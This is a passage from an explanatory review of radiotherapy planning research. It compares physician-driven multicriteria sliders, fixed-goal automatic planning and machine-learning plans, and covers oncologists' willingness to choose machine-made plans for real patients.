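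Müller and colleagues came closer to testing this. They let physicians use the sliders themselves to make plans for 12 patients with brain tumors and 10 with prostate cancer, all of whom had already been treated. Professional planners had made the original plans, also with sliders. Two weeks later, the physicians compared the two plans for each patient without knowing who had made them. They preferred the professional's plan for 12 patients and their own for five, and had no preference for the other five.

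If the physicians had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to five would still occur about 14 percent of the time. But the result doesn't support the idea that people get what they want by operating the menu themselves. The professionals had more practice, and they could change the objectives the software used to compute the menu, while the physicians mostly worked from standard templates. The physicians may also have wanted something slightly different two weeks later. For one brain tumor, the physician would have liked to go back and make a plan halfway between the two.

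Physicians also disagreed with each other. In the ten pairs of prostate plans, the first physician preferred the professional's plan six times and his or her own twice. A second physician, who hadn't made any of the plans, compared the same pairs and preferred the first physician's plan five times and the professional's three times. Someone who writes one objective for a whole hospital has to settle such disagreements, while a menu lets each physician decide separately.

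### A fixed list of goals

The best result for written objectives comes from Voet, Dirkx and colleagues (2013), in *Toward fully automated multicriterial plan generation*. Their software used the same ranked list of goals for every patient with head and neck cancer and produced one plan per treatment phase. Planners made a second plan in the usual way, and the treating physician saw both in the same layout and chose one for the patient. The physician chose the automatic plan in 32 of 33 comparisons.

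The list put covering the tumor first. The next goals were to reduce the average dose to each salivary gland to 39 Gy, where the estimated risk of serious damage is about 50 percent, and then to 20 Gy, where it is about 10 percent. Goals for the mouth, the spinal cord and other tissue came next, with further goals of 10 Gy and finally 2 Gy for the glands later in the list. If the software had reduced the gland doses as far as possible at the start, it might have given the mouth an unacceptable dose. The order therefore expresses how the value of sparing a gland changes as its dose falls, which a single weight on the average dose can't do.

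Voet and colleagues developed the list through trial runs on a small group of patients and discussions with two of the seven physicians in the study, and it suited the other five as well. In the one case where a physician chose the manual plan, the automatic plan had larger areas of excessive dose near the parotid glands. Those areas helped spare the glands, but the physician didn't think the trade-off was worthwhile. Small changes to the list could have prevented this.

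Some of the automatic plans' advantage came from their beams. The software also chose the beam directions, and its plans used an average of 8.6 beams, compared with 7.3 in the manual plans. The study compared a fixed objective with objectives that planners adjusted by hand, so we can't tell from it whether the physicians would have done better with sliders. The physicians could also reject the automatic plan, so they were still choosing between two plans.

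Krayenbuehl, Zamburlini and colleagues compared sliders directly with automatic planning in *Planning comparison of five automated treatment planning solutions for locally advanced head* (2018). They used five systems to plan treatments for the same 16 patients and ranked the systems by average dose to healthy organs, treating doses within 3 Gy of the lowest as ties. A system that automatically adjusted its objectives to meet set goals had the best average rank, 1.53. The sliders came second with 1.66, but the difference was not significant. However, the automatic system required about five minutes of a planner's work, while the sliders required nearly two hours according to the main text, or 340 minutes according to the abstract.

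This ranking is itself a written objective, because it gives four groups of organs equal weight. The sliders did better for the mouth and worse for the glands under the jaw. If the mouth counted twice, the sliders would come first, with 1.54 against 1.55. The study is good evidence that automatic planning saves work, but it doesn't establish which system's trade-offs a particular patient or physician would prefer.

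More recent work has automated multicriteria optimization too. *Validation of knowledge‐based and multicriterial optimization assistive auto‐planning algorithms for prostate VMAT*, published in November 2025, compared a scripted version of this method with software that learns from earlier plans. The scripted version produced clinically acceptable plans for 78 percent of 18 prostate cases and the learning software for 72 percent, a difference of one plan. Both took between 25 and 28 minutes on average.

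### The objectives behind the menu

Somebody has to write objectives before the software can compute a menu of plans. Craft notes that researchers have somewhat neglected this step because it is not mathematically difficult, although it strongly affects the results. No plan can satisfy fixed limits that are too strict, while limits that are too loose make the software compute many plans, including some that no physician would consider. In Krayenbuehl and colleagues' study, planners had to adjust the objectives and limits by hand for each patient before they could use the sliders, which probably explains some of the extra time.

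A menu also can't help with an aim its author left out. The novices in Kierkels and colleagues' study had no sliders for the muscles used in swallowing. Their plans had a lower estimated risk of dry mouth than the conventional plans, but about the same estimated risk of swallowing problems (37 percent, compared with 35 percent).

In *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning using AutoPlanning based multicriteria*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) made two menus for each of 60 patients with cancer of the upper throat. They based one on standard dose limits and the other on the doses that an automatic planning system had achieved for that patient. With the second menu, the average dose to part of the larynx was about 10 percent lower and the dose to the swallowing muscles about 8 percent lower. Coverage of the tumor and the doses to most other organs were essentially the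 same. Making the automatic plan beforehand added about five hours per patient.

The physician also used the automatic plan as a guide when choosing from the second menu, so the first menu may have lacked the better plans, or the physician may not have found them. Either way, a menu of supposedly Pareto-optimal plans didn't lead to the best available choice. A plan is Pareto-optimal only with respect to the objectives somebody has written, and the software can compute only some of the possible plans. The automatic plan improved the menu by supplying better objectives, so the two designs worked best together here.

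### When a real patient depends on the choice

Physicians may choose differently when their choice determines a patient's treatment. *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment of patients* (McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of this at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. The software learned from 99 earlier plans for prostate cancer and predicted a suitable treatment for each new patient. It learned how to trade one organ against another from these plans, which physicians had already used, so nobody had to write the trade-offs down.

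Oncologists compared a machine-made plan with a human-made one for each of 100 patients, without knowing which was which. According to UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), 50 of the patients had already been treated, so the choice could not affect their treatment. The other 50 were about to receive whichever plan the oncologist chose. The table combines the figures in Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?* with those in UroToday's *ASTRO 2022* (2022), a summary of a talk by Alejandro Berlin, one of the researchers.

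| Machine-made plans | Simulated choice | Real treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Rated acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Selected | 83% | 61% |
| Selected when superior to the human-made plan | 92% | 71% |

When the machine-made plan was better, oncologists rejected it 8 percent of the time in the exercise and 29 percent of the time for real patients. A decline in quality doesn't explain the change, because the machine-made plan was better for about 80 percent of patients in both groups. The groups contained different patients, and seven oncologists took part in the exercise while nine treated the real patients, which may account for some of the difference. McIntosh and colleagues attribute the increase in rejections mainly to a change in how the treating physicians perceived the machine-made plans.

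Tom Purdie, the study's senior author, told Borfitz (2021), in *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*, that when two plans were of similar quality, physicians seemed to go back to the kind they had used before. This could explain why the physicians in Voet and colleagues' study chose the automatic plan so often even though real treatment was at stake, since those plans were clearly better for most patients. (Purdie and McIntosh receive royalties from RaySearch for planning technology of this kind.)

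The study doesn't show whether the physicians' caution harmed anyone, because it compared choices and not patients' health afterwards. But it is a reason to be wary of experiments in which people choose from menus without consequences. The same concern applies to physicians' ratings in other studies. In *Prospective evaluation of AI-based BiCycle autoplanning for advanced cervical cancer brachytherapy* (2025), for example, physicians scored automatic plans for internal radiation treatment, but the software made those plans only after the patients had received manual ones. The physicians might have been more cautious if their scores had decided the treatment.

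Tsang and colleagues studied real choices at the same Toronto hospital, where planners routinely offered the oncologist more than one plan, such as one that favored covering the tumor and another that favored sparing healthy tissue. For 61 patients with brain tumors, the researchers added a machine-made plan to the one or two manual plans without telling the oncologists which was which. Oncologists selected the machine-made plan 22 times, compared with about 21 times expected by chance.

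The plans may have been equally good overall, or the oncologists may have been unable to tell which was best. The machine-made plans gave normal brain tissue about 1 Gy less on average, but Tsang and colleagues couldn't determine whether that matters to patients' outcomes. Finding out would require following patients for years, which would also show whether physicians who choose between predicted doses choose the best ones for their patients.
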